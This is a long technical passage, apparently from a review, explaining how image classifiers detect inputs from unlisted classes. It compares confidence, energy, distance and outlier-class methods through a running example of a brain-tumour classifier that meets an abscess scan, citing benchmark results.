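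In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with six for images of the other four classes. The same researchers trained another network on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains, and showed it 857 pictures of seven other kinds. They blurred the objects in pictures of the eight known kinds to find which features responded to the object and which to the background. Missing familiar features accounted for nearly all of the variation in the top logit. In the picture with the lowest top logit, they accounted for about 6.2 of a total drop of 7.5.

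The hypothesis also predicts that hiding part of a known object should make it look new. As predicted, when the group blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling them from new ones fell from 67% to 54%. For a hospital, this would mean false alarms on tumours that are partly hidden or badly imaged. The opposite error should occur when a scan shows a glioma and an abscess together, because the glioma supplies all the familiar features and nothing draws attention to the abscess.

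If new objects differ mainly in the features they lack, as the hypothesis holds, the top logit should detect them better than methods that measure how unusual the whole set of features is. It did so when Dietterich's group tested it on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 88% against 60% for a standard distance measure. But Pearce and colleagues found that a statistical model of the features beat softmax entropy by 4.2 points on average. The two results are not strictly comparable, since Pearce and colleagues used a more flexible model, a different softmax-based score and separate image collections, whereas Dietterich's group held back classes from a single collection. Still, odd combinations of features evidently carry some information that the top logit misses. The hypothesis seems sound as an account of how the standard score works, but less so as a claim about the limits of what the features contain.

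Li and colleagues found more of this unused information in networks trained on ImageNet by keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar images. This improved the distance measure by more than 10 points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose the directions, and directions that worked for one set often made detection worse for another. A hospital would have to collect abscess scans before it could tune its detector to abscesses this way.

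### Do larger models and more data help?

Larger models trained on more varied images learn more features, and some of these will happen to distinguish new classes. To test how much this helps, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both known and unfamiliar images. No real detector could do this, so they treated the classifier's error rate as the lowest that any detector using those features could achieve. For the largest model they tried, which was trained on images from across the internet, this error was still over 5% on the hardest test. They call the error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a more complex classifier, or one that also used the network's earlier layers, might separate some of the remaining images.

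*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 networks with the same architecture but different training methods, and finds that accuracy on the known classes doesn't reliably predict how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. This fits the argument about features, since a network can become very good at telling gliomas from meningiomas without learning anything about infections.

Some methods try to measure the uncertainty in a model's weights, for instance by training several networks and checking where they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks with more training examples of the known classes, even though new classes are no less likely to appear. When they trained a final layer to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, adding data made its uncertainty less useful for detecting new classes, until it did little better than an ordinary network. They tested only one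 layer on top of fixed features, and a more flexible model could stay uncertain about regions where it has no data. Such a method also helped in the lymph node study described earlier, where the network with ten output branches caught more lymphoma than the ordinary one. Still, these methods could get worse at detecting new classes as a hospital collects more tumour scans.

### Why calibration does not solve the problem

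A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Many networks are overconfident even on known classes. *ADS-C* (2026) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a median confidence above 99.999% on its evaluation images.

Engineers usually correct this after training, using a separate set of labelled examples. The idea is about as old as the complaint about softmax. In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and leCun reported "numerous difficulties" when they trained a digit reader with softmax. They preferred to train the network without softmax, run the trained network on a calibration set, and calculate probabilities from where each digit's outputs clustered. But their categories were the ten digits, so the method would have classified a letter as a probable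 zero if its outputs fell among those for zeros.

Temperature scaling, a common modern method, divides every logit by a number T. With T = 2, logits of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in glioma drops from 93.6% to 73.6%. The drop is the same whether the image shows a glioma or an abscess with those logits. Temperature scaling also doesn't help with the scaled-up inputs in the theorem, as Hein and colleagues note, because a larger α offsets any fixed T.

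Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 tumour scans a confidence of 93.6% and labels 936 of them correctly, which is perfect calibration. Now add 250 scans of abscesses, which it has no class for, with the same confidence. It gets all of them wrong, so its accuracy falls to 936 of 1,250, or about 75%. Engineers could raise the temperature until the confidence matched, but every abscess answer would still be wrong, the classifier would be underconfident about tumours, and the setting would be wrong for any hospital with a different share of abscesses.

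Good calibration can interfere with detecting unlisted classes. A calibrated model should split its probability on a borderline scan, so a detector that rejects low-confidence predictions will reject the scan even when it shows a listed disease. Li and colleagues found this problem with ImageNet pictures that contain objects from several listed classes. The networks' predictions were appropriately uncertain, and that uncertainty separated these pictures from images of unlisted classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

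Conformal prediction offers a firmer guarantee than calibration, but it doesn't cover unlisted classes either. It gives a set of possible answers instead of one, large enough to include the right answer in, say, 95% of cases. The guarantee holds for any distribution of data, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free". A hospital that calibrated on tumour scans could expect the set to include the right tumour for 95% of its tumour patients. For a patient with an abscess, even a set containing all three tumours would leave out the right answer.

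## Can a threshold on confidence, or on a better score, catch the unknowns?

The simplest way to make a closed-set classifier reject an input is to leave the network unchanged and put a threshold on a score. Researchers call such methods post hoc because they work on an already trained network. They need no examples of what to reject, such as abscess scans, so they suit a hospital that cannot predict what will turn up. The methods differ mainly in the score they use.

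### Softmax confidence as a baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tried the most obvious score, softmax confidence. They trained networks on digits, photographs, film reviews, news stories and speech, and measured how well confidence separated familiar test data from unfamiliar data. They did not trust it as a probability, because their digit network was 91% confident on average on random noise. Yet the AUROC for telling digits from that noise was 90%, because the network was usually even more confident about digits. A detector can work even when both scores are high, as long as unfamiliar inputs score lower than familiar ones.

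The baseline did well when the two sources were very different. A network trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles had an AUROC of 95% against photographs of scenes. The baseline did worse when the sources were more alike. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to recognise 15 newsgroups by topic and tested it on five others, the AUROC was 75%. A network that labelled parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* had an AUROC of 80% against tweets but only 61% against blog posts, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

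Hendrycks and Gimpel hoped others would soon beat these results. Nearly a decade later, Li and colleagues still described softmax confidence as highly competitive.

### Scores that use the logits directly

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so an obvious improvement is to skip softmax and use the largest logit:

score = max(z₁, z₂, …, zₖ)

The two scans that softmax could not tell apart, with logits of 4, 1, 0 and −6, −9, −10, now score 4 and −6.

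Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits:

score = log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

The sum inside the brackets is the denominator of softmax. For the first scan the sum is 58.3, so the score is its natural logarithm, 4.07. The second scan's score is −5.93, which is 10 lower because every logit is 10 lower. The name "energy" comes from physics, where likely states have low energy. Liu and colleagues therefore define energy as minus this score, so familiar inputs should have low energy. The formula above gives the negative energy, so a higher score means a more familiar input.

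The logarithm of the softmax confidence is the largest logit minus the negative energy. That is 4 − 4.07 for the first scan and −6 + 5.93 for the second, or about −0.07 for both. Both quantities tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the useful signal. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the network's confidence was 1.00 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

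Switching from softmax confidence to energy cut a CIFAR-10 network's FPR at 95% TPR from 51% to 33%, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images. AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9% on average, and it fell for two of the collections. Energy helped at the strict cut-off that engineers often choose, but not much across the whole range of cut-offs.

Energy is usually close to the largest logit. It is never lower than that logit, and with K classes it is higher by at most log K, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for 1,000. When one logit is much larger than the rest, as in the abscess example, energy is almost equal to it.

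Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. This is not guaranteed, because the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy without changing those probabilities. The evidence for using energy is therefore mainly experimental. No score computed from the logits, including energy, can separate an abscess from a glioma if both produce the same three logits.

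### Distance from the training examples

Other scores go back one step, to the features from which the network calculates its logits. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the nearest class:

score = −min over classes c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

f is the image's list of features, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ measures how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. The Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in a direction where known images vary a lot. Suppose one feature typically varies by 3 units among gliomas and another, unrelated feature by 0.5. A deviation of 3 units from the glioma average adds (3/3)², or 1, to the distance if it is on the first feature, and (3/0.5)², or 36, if it is on the second.

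This works best if each class forms a single rounded cloud in feature space. The nearest-neighbour score drops that assumption. It stores the features of the training images and measures the distance to the kth closest one:

score = −‖f − f₍ₖ₎‖

If k is 10, for example, a scan counts as familiar only if at least ten training scans have similar features.

Both scores are less reliable for rare diseases. *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) points out that a rare class has few training images, spread thinly through feature space, which makes distances to it unstable. Networks also tend to give rare classes lower confidence. A detector may therefore reject patients whose rare disease is on the list, and these may be the patients a doctor most wanted help with.

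OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult introduced in 2016, uses distances to adjust the logits. Ge and Wang (2021), in *Evaluation of Various Open-Set Medical Imaging Tasks with Deep Neural Networks*, describe how it represents each known class by the average output of the network for that class. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the distances of the training examples that lie farthest from the average. The curve gives each class a weight wᵢ, which is near 1 if the new image is at an ordinary distance and falls towards 0 if it is unusually far away. OpenMax keeps the share wᵢ of each logit and moves the rest to an extra "unknown" class:

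new zᵢ = wᵢzᵢ  and  z_unknown = (1 − w₁)z₁ + … + (1 − wₖ)zₖ

Suppose the abscess scan, with logits of 4, 1 and 0, lies far from the average glioma, so glioma's weight is 0.25 and the other two weights are 1. Glioma keeps a logit of 1, and the unknown class receives the other 3. Softmax over all four classes then gives the unknown class 76% and glioma 10%. If the scan were closer to the average glioma and the weight were 0.75, glioma would keep a logit of 3 and get 76%. OpenMax can give "none of these" a probability without training examples of it, but it depends on the abscess lying far from the gliomas. Ge and Wang tested OpenMax and three other methods on images of skin, retinas and chests, and concluded that current techniques were insufficient for unknown inputs.

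### Does a more accurate classifier detect more?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that much of the apparent progress in this field came from better training of the underlying classifier. They trained networks on some of the classes in standard image collections and tested them on the others. Accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the unknown ones. On ImageNet, across many network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones.

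Vaze and colleagues then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied distortions of the training images, and label smoothing, which sets the training target below 100% confidence. On the hardest standard test, which uses 20 known and 180 unknown classes from a reduced version of ImageNet, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose from a previously published 57.7% to 82.7%. Using the largest logit instead added only 0.3 points. The best specialised method had scored 79.3%. When they gave another leading method the same improved training, its average lead over the plain classifier disappeared.

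The most accurate classifier a hospital can buy is not always the best at detecting unknown classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compared 56 networks of one design and found that detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, then declined slightly. The least accurate networks were mostly trained to resist adversarial examples, while the most accurate used heavy regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images. This regularisation squeezed the largest logits into a narrower range, so known and unknown images overlapped more.

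The two findings can be reconciled by looking at which networks each study compared. Vaze and colleagues started with small, undertrained networks or compared designs of different sizes, whereas *One Model, Many Behaviors* kept the design fixed and followed accuracy past the point where the network was already good. The decline in detection was also very weak, with a correlation of −0.08. It was pronounced for some methods that trim or rescale the network's features and absent for others. A hospital can expect better detection from replacing a poor classifier with a good one, but not from gaining the last few points of accuracy.

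### How much do the newer scores help?

*AOE* (2026) reports that, under the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark's rules, softmax confidence let through 48% of near unknowns and 32% of far ones at 95% TPR for networks trained on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 55% and 59%. The far unknowns were harder than the near ones for CIFAR-100, which can happen because "near" and "far" describe the images and don't guarantee how a particular network will respond to them.

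For ImageNet, *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) gives results for several scores on one network. The near unknowns below come from the 1,000 harder categories that Vaze and colleagues chose because they are close in meaning to the known ones. The far unknowns come from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and wildlife photos. ViM combines logits with distance by adding an artificial "unknown" logit, calculated from the part of an image's features that known images hardly use.

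| Score | Near: AUROC | Near: FPR at 95% TPR | Far: AUROC | Far: FPR at 95% TPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 76.9% | 74.5% | 94.0% | 27.4% |
| Largest logit | 77.6% | 69.7% | 97.2% | 13.2% |
| Energy | 77.0% | 71.2% | 97.4% | 12.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.1% | 80.6% | 96.3% | 17.9% |
| ViM | 76.5% | 73.3% | 99.3% | 3.2% |

Better scores nearly solve the far test, where ViM let through about one image in 30 instead of more than one in four, but they barely help on the near test. Even GEN, the entropy-based score that did best there, let through 68.6% of images.

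*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) confirms this with a harder set of near unknowns. It compares 21 post-hoc scores on each of eight networks trained with labels, and every combination accepted most of the unknown images at 95% TPR. Variants of the Mahalanobis score did best on six of the eight networks, but only by small margins. A stronger network did not solve the problem either. These results matter most for the hospital because an abscess among brain tumours is a near unknown.

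### Do the rankings hold for medical images?

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is a medical counterpart to OpenOOD that tested 24 post-hoc methods. One classifier identified dividing cells in tumour tissue, another identified surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and a third used brain scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from those with normal cognition. The near unknowns included cells from other cancers, instruments missing from the training videos, and scans of patients with strokes or gliomas. The far unknowns included bowel polyps, eye operations, and scans of the heart and abdomen.

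The supplement to *OpenMIBOOD* gives the average AUROC of each kind of method:

| What the score uses | Dividing cells | Surgical instruments | Brain scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features | 66.1% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Features and outputs combined | 57.2% | 50.7% | 69.9% |
| Outputs only (softmax, logits, energy and so on) | 55.8% | 49.5% | 52.1% |

Scores based on the classifier's outputs were close to guessing on all three tasks, although they do reasonably well on everyday photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that a hospital choosing its method from a benchmark of everyday photographs would probably choose badly. One likely reason for the poor result on brain scans is that the classifier has only two classes, so its softmax confidence depends only on the gap between two logits, which carries little information about whether a scan is unfamiliar.

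The four best methods had AUROCs of 94% to nearly 100% on the stroke and glioma scans. But the stroke scans came from 29 other groups of patients, and the glioma scans from a separate collection whose creators had already processed them. Gutbrod and colleagues standardised the scans as far as they could by resampling them and removing the skull, but a distance score could still partly reflect a scan's source instead of the disease in it. A fairer test for the hospital would use tumours and abscesses from the same scanners.

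Gutbrod and colleagues would consider some of that sensitivity useful. They want detectors to flag scans from an unfamiliar machine, because medical training sets are often too small to make a classifier reliable on such scans. A hospital that wants to keep using its classifier after buying a new scanner would consider the same flags false alarms.

### Why a black mark can be harder to detect than a red one

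*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the 40 detection methods it tested were worse at detecting an unexpected object if its colour differed from that of the region the classifier relied on. Similarly, in a psychology experiment, people counting the passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the game.

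Researchers trained a network to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, using only images without ink marks, rulers or colour charts, and then tested it on images that had them. With the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. Red and black marks might differ in ways other than colour, so the researchers also recoloured colour charts digitally while keeping their texture. Most methods still did better on the lesion-coloured versions.

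In a second experiment, Anthony and colleagues changed the classifier instead of the object. They trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on a chest X-ray, and added small squares to the test images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the heart in every training image and retrained the network, dark squares became easier to detect.

Distance scores declined most. On the real skin images, methods based on features lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the object's colour did not match the lesions, compared with 1.5 points for methods based mainly on the network's outputs. The Mahalanobis score discounts deviations in directions where the training images already vary a lot, and colour tended to change the features along those directions, which may explain the loss. Removing the five directions most sensitive to the objects'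 colour narrowed the gap, even when the researchers chose the directions using colour charts and tested them on ink. But this requires example objects, which a post-hoc method was supposed to avoid. Randomly changing the colours of the training images improved some scores and worsened others, and the stronger version reduced accuracy by 5.5 points.

Despite this loss, a hospital need not give up distance scores, because which score is better depends on the unlisted object. On colour charts, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 95% or more for both matching and non-matching colours, compared with 55% to 57% for softmax confidence. On ink of non-matching colours, softmax confidence did better, with 69% against 64% for the Mahalanobis score.

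Most of these tests also concerned marks on pictures of listed diseases, so they provide little direct evidence about unlisted diseases. In the 2019 skin cancer contest, resemblance seemed to have the opposite effect, as algorithms mistook pink scars for basal cell carcinomas. Both results could be right, because a scar can replace the lesion and have the features of a known class, whereas red ink adds an oddly shaped object in a colour the network already responds to.

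### Are these scores measuring the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the scores will be enough, because none of them measures whether an image belongs to an unlisted class. A distance score measures how unusual the image's features are, and a confidence score measures how strongly the model favors one listed class over the others. A hospital scan of an abscess, which is not on the list, can have ordinary features and receive a confident label, so both scores can miss it.

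Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, thresholds on softmax confidence, entropy, the largest logit and energy that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. On pictures of striped textures, the scores tested did no better than guessing. Combining confidence with distance did not reliably help, because both kinds of score depend on the same features and can fail on the same image.

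They also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted over 90% of the examples from two other collections. This evidence is less convincing because one of the collections uses the same three labels as the training data, so a user may want the model to accept those examples.

An image's probability density, meaning how common such an image is among known ones, can also fail as a score, though it may seem more principled. In a simple example from Li and colleagues, known inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and unknown inputs are scattered around 2, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers −2 and 2 are equally rare among known inputs, so a perfect density model gives them the same score. But if known and unknown inputs are equally common, 2 is about 7 times as likely to be unknown as known, while −2 is about 400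 times as likely to be known as unknown. Density alone cannot separate the two numbers, because the answer also depends on where the unknown inputs lie.

Any score that uses only known inputs depends on an assumption about what unknown inputs will look like. For the Mahalanobis score, the assumption is in effect that they will differ from known images in directions where those images vary little. This held for colour charts but not for black ink.

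*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) largely agrees with Li and colleagues but finds that some reported failures have a simpler cause. In one benchmark, the supposed unknowns included a class from the training data. The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, worse than guessing, which can happen when the "unknown" images are among the most familiar to the model. Correcting the test protocol raised it to 91.1%. This flaw does not explain the failures that Li and colleagues found on clean benchmarks, but a very low score is a good reason to check the test images first.

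Softmax confidence does not measure novelty, but it still rejects most of the wildlife photographs in the ImageNet test above, and ViM rejects nearly all of them. That may be enough for a hospital worried about knee X-rays sent to the wrong program. Li and colleagues' objection matters most for unlisted diseases that look like listed ones.

They advise deciding first whether a system should detect a change or cope with it. For example, it should cope with a new scanner but detect a new disease. They also recommend training on many classes beforehand, which generally helps but isn't enough. They consider adding a class for "anything else" the most natural fix, provided its training examples resemble what the system will encounter.

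### Setting a threshold for patients

A score becomes a decision only when someone chooses a cut-off. Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, show how to choose one without any examples of the unknown classes. Their classifier assigns 15-second windows of recorded electrical brain activity to one of four common seizure types. Four rarer types, including absence and myoclonic seizures, serve as the unknowns.

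The researchers divided the patients with common seizures into three groups. They trained the classifier on the first group, calculated scores for the second, and set the cut-off so that 5% of those scores fell below it. They kept the third group for testing. If they had set the cut-off using the training patients, whose recordings the classifier had already fitted, it would probably have been too high, and the classifier would have rejected too many new patients.

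This procedure is designed to reject 5% of windows showing known seizures, but it doesn't control or estimate how many unknown seizures will pass. To measure that, a hospital needs examples of unknown seizures, and the result would hold only for seizures like those examples. The winners of the skin cancer contest had the same problem when they could not choose a cut-off for their ninth class.

In this case, many unknown seizures would pass the threshold. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues compared seven scores, including softmax confidence, the largest logit, energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours. The best, Mahalanobis distance, had an average AUROC of 66% on the rare types, and its lead over the next best was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. When the researchers removed one of the four common types from training and treated it as unknown, the AUROC of every score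 fell to between 54% and 58%. Only 17 patients had the rare types, so the exact figures are uncertain. The test may also be unusually hard because two of the known classes, "focal non-specific" and "generalised non-specific", are broad. An absence seizure is a kind of generalised seizure, so labelling it "generalised non-specific" would be vague but not completely wrong.

Even the 5% can mislead, because it is an average over windows. The researchers found that rejections were very uneven between patients, whichever score they used. If 20 patients with known seizures each contribute 50 windows, a 5% rejection rate means 50 rejected windows. These could be two or three from each patient, which a doctor would hardly notice, or all 50 from one patient, for whom the system would be useless.

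## What does a model learn from an added outlier class?

An outlier class gives the tumour classifier a fourth answer, "none of these". The designers train the classifier to give that answer using scans that belong in this class, such as strokes and cysts. In general, a model with K known classes gains a class K+1, so softmax no longer divides all the probability among the known classes.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive what an ideal model would learn from this training. Let p(i) be the share of training scans that show known classes, and p(o) = 1 − p(i) the share that are outliers. The density p(x|i) measures how thickly known scans cluster around an image x, and p(x|o) does the same for the training outliers. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a training scan at x shows a known class is

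p(i|x) = p(i) × p(x|i) / [p(i) × p(x|i) + p(o) × p(x|o)]

Training usually minimises cross-entropy, which penalises the model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Suppose a fraction q of the training scans at x are outliers, so q = 1 − p(i|x), and the model gives the outlier class a probability of r. The part of the average penalty that depends on r is

−q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r)

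Its derivative, −q/r + (1 − q)/(1 − r), is zero only when r = q. The ideal outlier output is therefore 1 − p(i|x), and each known class k gets p(i|x) × p(k|x, i), where p(k|x, i) is the probability of k if the scan shows a known class.

A closed-set classifier could not calculate this product because it had no estimate of the chance that a scan shows one of the three tumours at all. The outlier class supplies an estimate, but only for the training set. The model learns the boundary between scans of those tumours and the particular outliers its designers collected.

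### When the clinic's outliers differ from the training outliers

Suppose the outlier images include no abscesses, and take a point x where abscesses cluster. The density of tumour scans there is 0.02, and the density of training outliers is 0.001. If the training set contains equal numbers of tumours and outliers, p(i) and p(o) cancel:

p(i|x) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001) = 95%

The ideal model assigns a 95% probability that the scan shows a listed tumour. But if most unlisted scans in the clinic show abscesses, the density of unlisted scans at x might be 0.2. With equal numbers of listed and unlisted scans again, the correct probability is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.2), or 9%.

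More data of the same kind would not help. If the densities are the shares of each class's scans that fall in a small region around x, then 1,000 tumours and 1,000 training outliers would put 20 tumours and one outlier there, and 100,000 of each would put 2,000 tumours and 100 outliers there. The probability of a tumour would be 95% in both cases. Different outliers would help. Replacing a tenth of them with unlisted scans from the clinic would raise the outlier density to 0.0209 and lower the probability to 49%.

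Getting the proportion of outliers wrong is a milder problem than getting their density wrong. If only 2% of the clinic's patients had an unlisted condition, the right probability of "known" would be 83% instead of 9%. But a wrong proportion multiplies the odds of "known" by the same factor for every scan, so the scans stay in the same order and engineers can compensate by moving the threshold. A wrong density changes the odds by different factors for different scans. This can put the scans in the wrong order, which moving the threshold can't fix.

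The formula is undefined where both densities are zero, so Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest choosing training outliers that cover all possible inputs. Uniform random noise does this, but it is a poor choice. They prove that an ideal model trained against such noise ranks images by their density among known images. Learning to tell tumours from noise teaches a model little about other diseases, which is one reason density alone is a weak detector.

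All this describes an ideal model with unlimited data. A real network must generalise from a limited number of images, and may do better or worse than the formula implies. If it learned from strokes to notice a sign that abscesses also show, it might reject abscesses it had never seen. The training objective does not require this, so any such success would come from the features the network happens to learn.

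### Three ways to score an input

Engineers can use example outliers in several ways. They can add an extra class and read its output directly, or add the class but use the largest known-class probability as the score. They can also use outlier exposure, which keeps the original K classes and trains the model to give each of them a probability of 1/K for every outlier. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) introduced the loss function for this in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*.

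Let m be the largest of the probabilities p(k|x, i), which is the confidence of an ideal closed-set classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the ideal scores are:

outlier output: s₁ = 1 − p(K+1|x) = p(i|x)

largest known-class probability: s₂ = p(i|x) × m

outlier exposure: s₃ = p(i|x) × (m − 1/K) + 1/K

A higher score means a more familiar input in each case. The formulas look alike, but they can put the same scans in three different orders. Here are three invented scans for the tumour classifier, where K is 3:

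| Scan | Confidence among the tumours (m) | Outlier output (s₁) | Largest known-class probability (s₂) | Outlier exposure (s₃) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: probably a tumour, type unclear | 50% | 90% | 45% | 48% |
| B: possibly a tumour, type clear | 95% | 60% | 57% | 70% |
| C: probably not a tumour, but looks most like one type | 95% | 40% | 38% | 58% |

The outlier output ranks the scans in the order A, B, C. The largest known-class probability gives B, A, C, and outlier exposure gives B, C, A. If the clinic's outliers resemble the training outliers, the outlier output is the best possible score, and the other two penalise scan A only because its tumour is hard to identify. If the clinic's outliers are different, the classifier's confidence adds information that does not depend on the choice of training outliers. At the point where abscesses cluster, the outlier output was 95%.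 Multiplying by m would lower the score substantially if the classifier rated two tumours about equally likely, but hardly at all if it were confident of a glioma.

Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a case where outlier exposure fails completely. A model identifies the issuing country from photographs of one-euro coins, with pictures of poker chips as outliers. One side of the coin is the same for every country. With 20 countries, the ideal model trained by outlier exposure gives each country 5% for both the common side and a poker chip, so no score based on its output can separate the two. The ideal model with an added outlier class gives that class near 0% for the common side and 100% for the chip. Its largest country probability also separates them, at 5% for the common side and 0% for the chip.

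When nobody knows what inputs will turn up, they recommend the largest known-class probability as the safest choice, although the methods differed little in their experiments. They leave open whether outlier exposure is ever fundamentally better. If engineers train the energy score described earlier on outliers, its ideal version ranks inputs exactly as the outlier output does, so it is not a separate alternative.

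A hospital may skip the scores and accept the most probable of the K+1 answers, but that is yet another rule. Suppose p(i|x), the probability that the scan shows a listed tumour, is 60%, and the three listed tumours are equally likely. Each tumour gets 20% and the outlier class gets 40%, so the program outputs "none of these" even though a listed tumour is more likely than not.

### What has to carry over to new outliers

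An outlier class is useful against unknown unknowns only if rejecting the training outliers leads the model to reject everything else that is unlisted. Dhamija and colleagues write this assumption out. If the model gives every training outlier a probability near 1 of being unknown, then for every other unlisted input z and every known class c,

P(unknown | z) > P(c | z)

They note that this is true by construction for most academic datasets, but that the real world has a "near infinite variety" of inputs to reject. The assumption fails in the abscess example, because an ideal model could reject nearly all of its training outliers and still be 95% sure that the abscess was a tumour.

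A network trained to reject one kind of outlier may still accept others. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to spread its probability evenly across the classes when shown pictures of house numbers. It then rejected 99.8% of house numbers but only about 10% of pictures of scenes, slightly fewer than an ordinary network did. In the reverse experiment, a house-number network trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers rejected essentially all the scenes. This may be because CIFAR-10 is a more varied set of outliers than house numbers, though scenes are also easier to tell from house numbers than from CIFAR-10 photographs.

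Dhamija and colleagues also object that the extra class forces the features of all outliers into one region of feature space, however much some of them resemble a known class. In the last layer, each class has one set of weights, so the region where a class has the highest logit is convex. If the features of a stroke and those of a cyst both fall in the outlier region, so does every point on the straight line between them. The network therefore has to keep the features of tumours off every such line. An abscess that shares most of its features with a glioma would have to end up far from the gliomas and near the strokes.

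Dhamija and colleagues showed this with a small network that describes each image by only two features. They trained it on handwritten digits, with letters as the outlier class, and then showed it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Most fell in the outlier region, but many fell among the digits, and the network gave some of these a high probability of being a particular digit.

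Their alternative trains the network to spread an outlier's probability evenly across the known classes, as outlier exposure does. They prove that, if the last layer has no constant terms, this loss is lowest when all of an outlier's features are zero, because every logit is then zero. An outlier can therefore still partly resemble a glioma, as long as its features are weak. A stronger version, the Objectosphere loss, pushes outliers' features towards zero and those of known inputs above a minimum strength. This removes the need for a single outlier region, but it still relies on new outliers producing weak features, as the training outliers do.

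### The case for a separate class

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue for the extra class from Hein and colleagues' theorem that some class almost always gets near-total confidence far from the training data. With outlier exposure, that class has to be a known one, because there are no others, and training does not enforce the exact ties between classes that would prevent this. Adding an extra class lets the classifier assign that confidence to "none of these", where it does no harm.

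The argument matters most when the training outliers lie close to the known data. Lee and colleagues suggested that such outliers are the most useful because their effect might spread from the boundary to everything beyond it. In their test, the known inputs were two clusters of points on a plane. The network remained overconfident near the clusters when they drew 100 outliers from a large square, but was confident only on the clusters when they drew 100 from a smaller square around them.

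Vernekar and colleagues tried a similar problem with outliers placed tightly around the two clusters. A network trained to give outliers even probabilities across the classes was highly confident about many points further out, while a network with a reject class rejected them. Both methods worked when the training outliers covered the whole test area. These results may differ from those of Lee and colleagues because of how far out the training outliers extended.

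Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that they "can't theoretically guarantee" that training will make the classifier choose the reject class everywhere far from the training data. They tested data with very few dimensions, and surrounding a class with outliers is much harder for images. When they produced the outliers with a generative network, as Lee and colleagues had proposed, the outliers failed to cover the class boundary even in two dimensions. Lee and colleagues had also tried a reject class and found it worse, which Vernekar and colleagues suggest was due to this incomplete coverage. Pixel values are also limited, so an image can only be so far from the training data. The argument is a good reason to add a reject class for unknowns far from the training data, but it offers little help with an abscess that looks like a glioma.

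### Open-space risk

Open-space risk roughly measures what an outlier class achieves. It is the share, by volume, of a known class's region that lies in "open space", far from every training example. Scheirer and colleagues minimise this risk plus a weighted measure of the training errors. Both terms are necessary because a model that assigned no input to a known class would have no open-space risk but would reject every tumour. A closed-set classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still assign all of open space to its known classes.

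Suppose a classifier sorts scans into meningiomas and gliomas using one feature that ranges from −45 to 55. All the training tumours have values between 0 and 10, and everything outside that range counts as open space. The classifier calls a scan a meningioma below 5 and a glioma above 5. The glioma region is 50 units long and 45 of those units are open space, so its open space risk is 90%. The meningioma region has the same risk.

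Now the designers add an outlier class trained on strokes, which cluster around 12, and this puts the boundary between gliomas and outliers at 11. The glioma region shrinks to 6 units, of which one is open space, and its risk falls to 17%. The meningioma region still extends to −45, with a risk of 90%, because no training outlier lies on that side. The outlier class limits a known class's region only in the directions where the designers supplied outliers.

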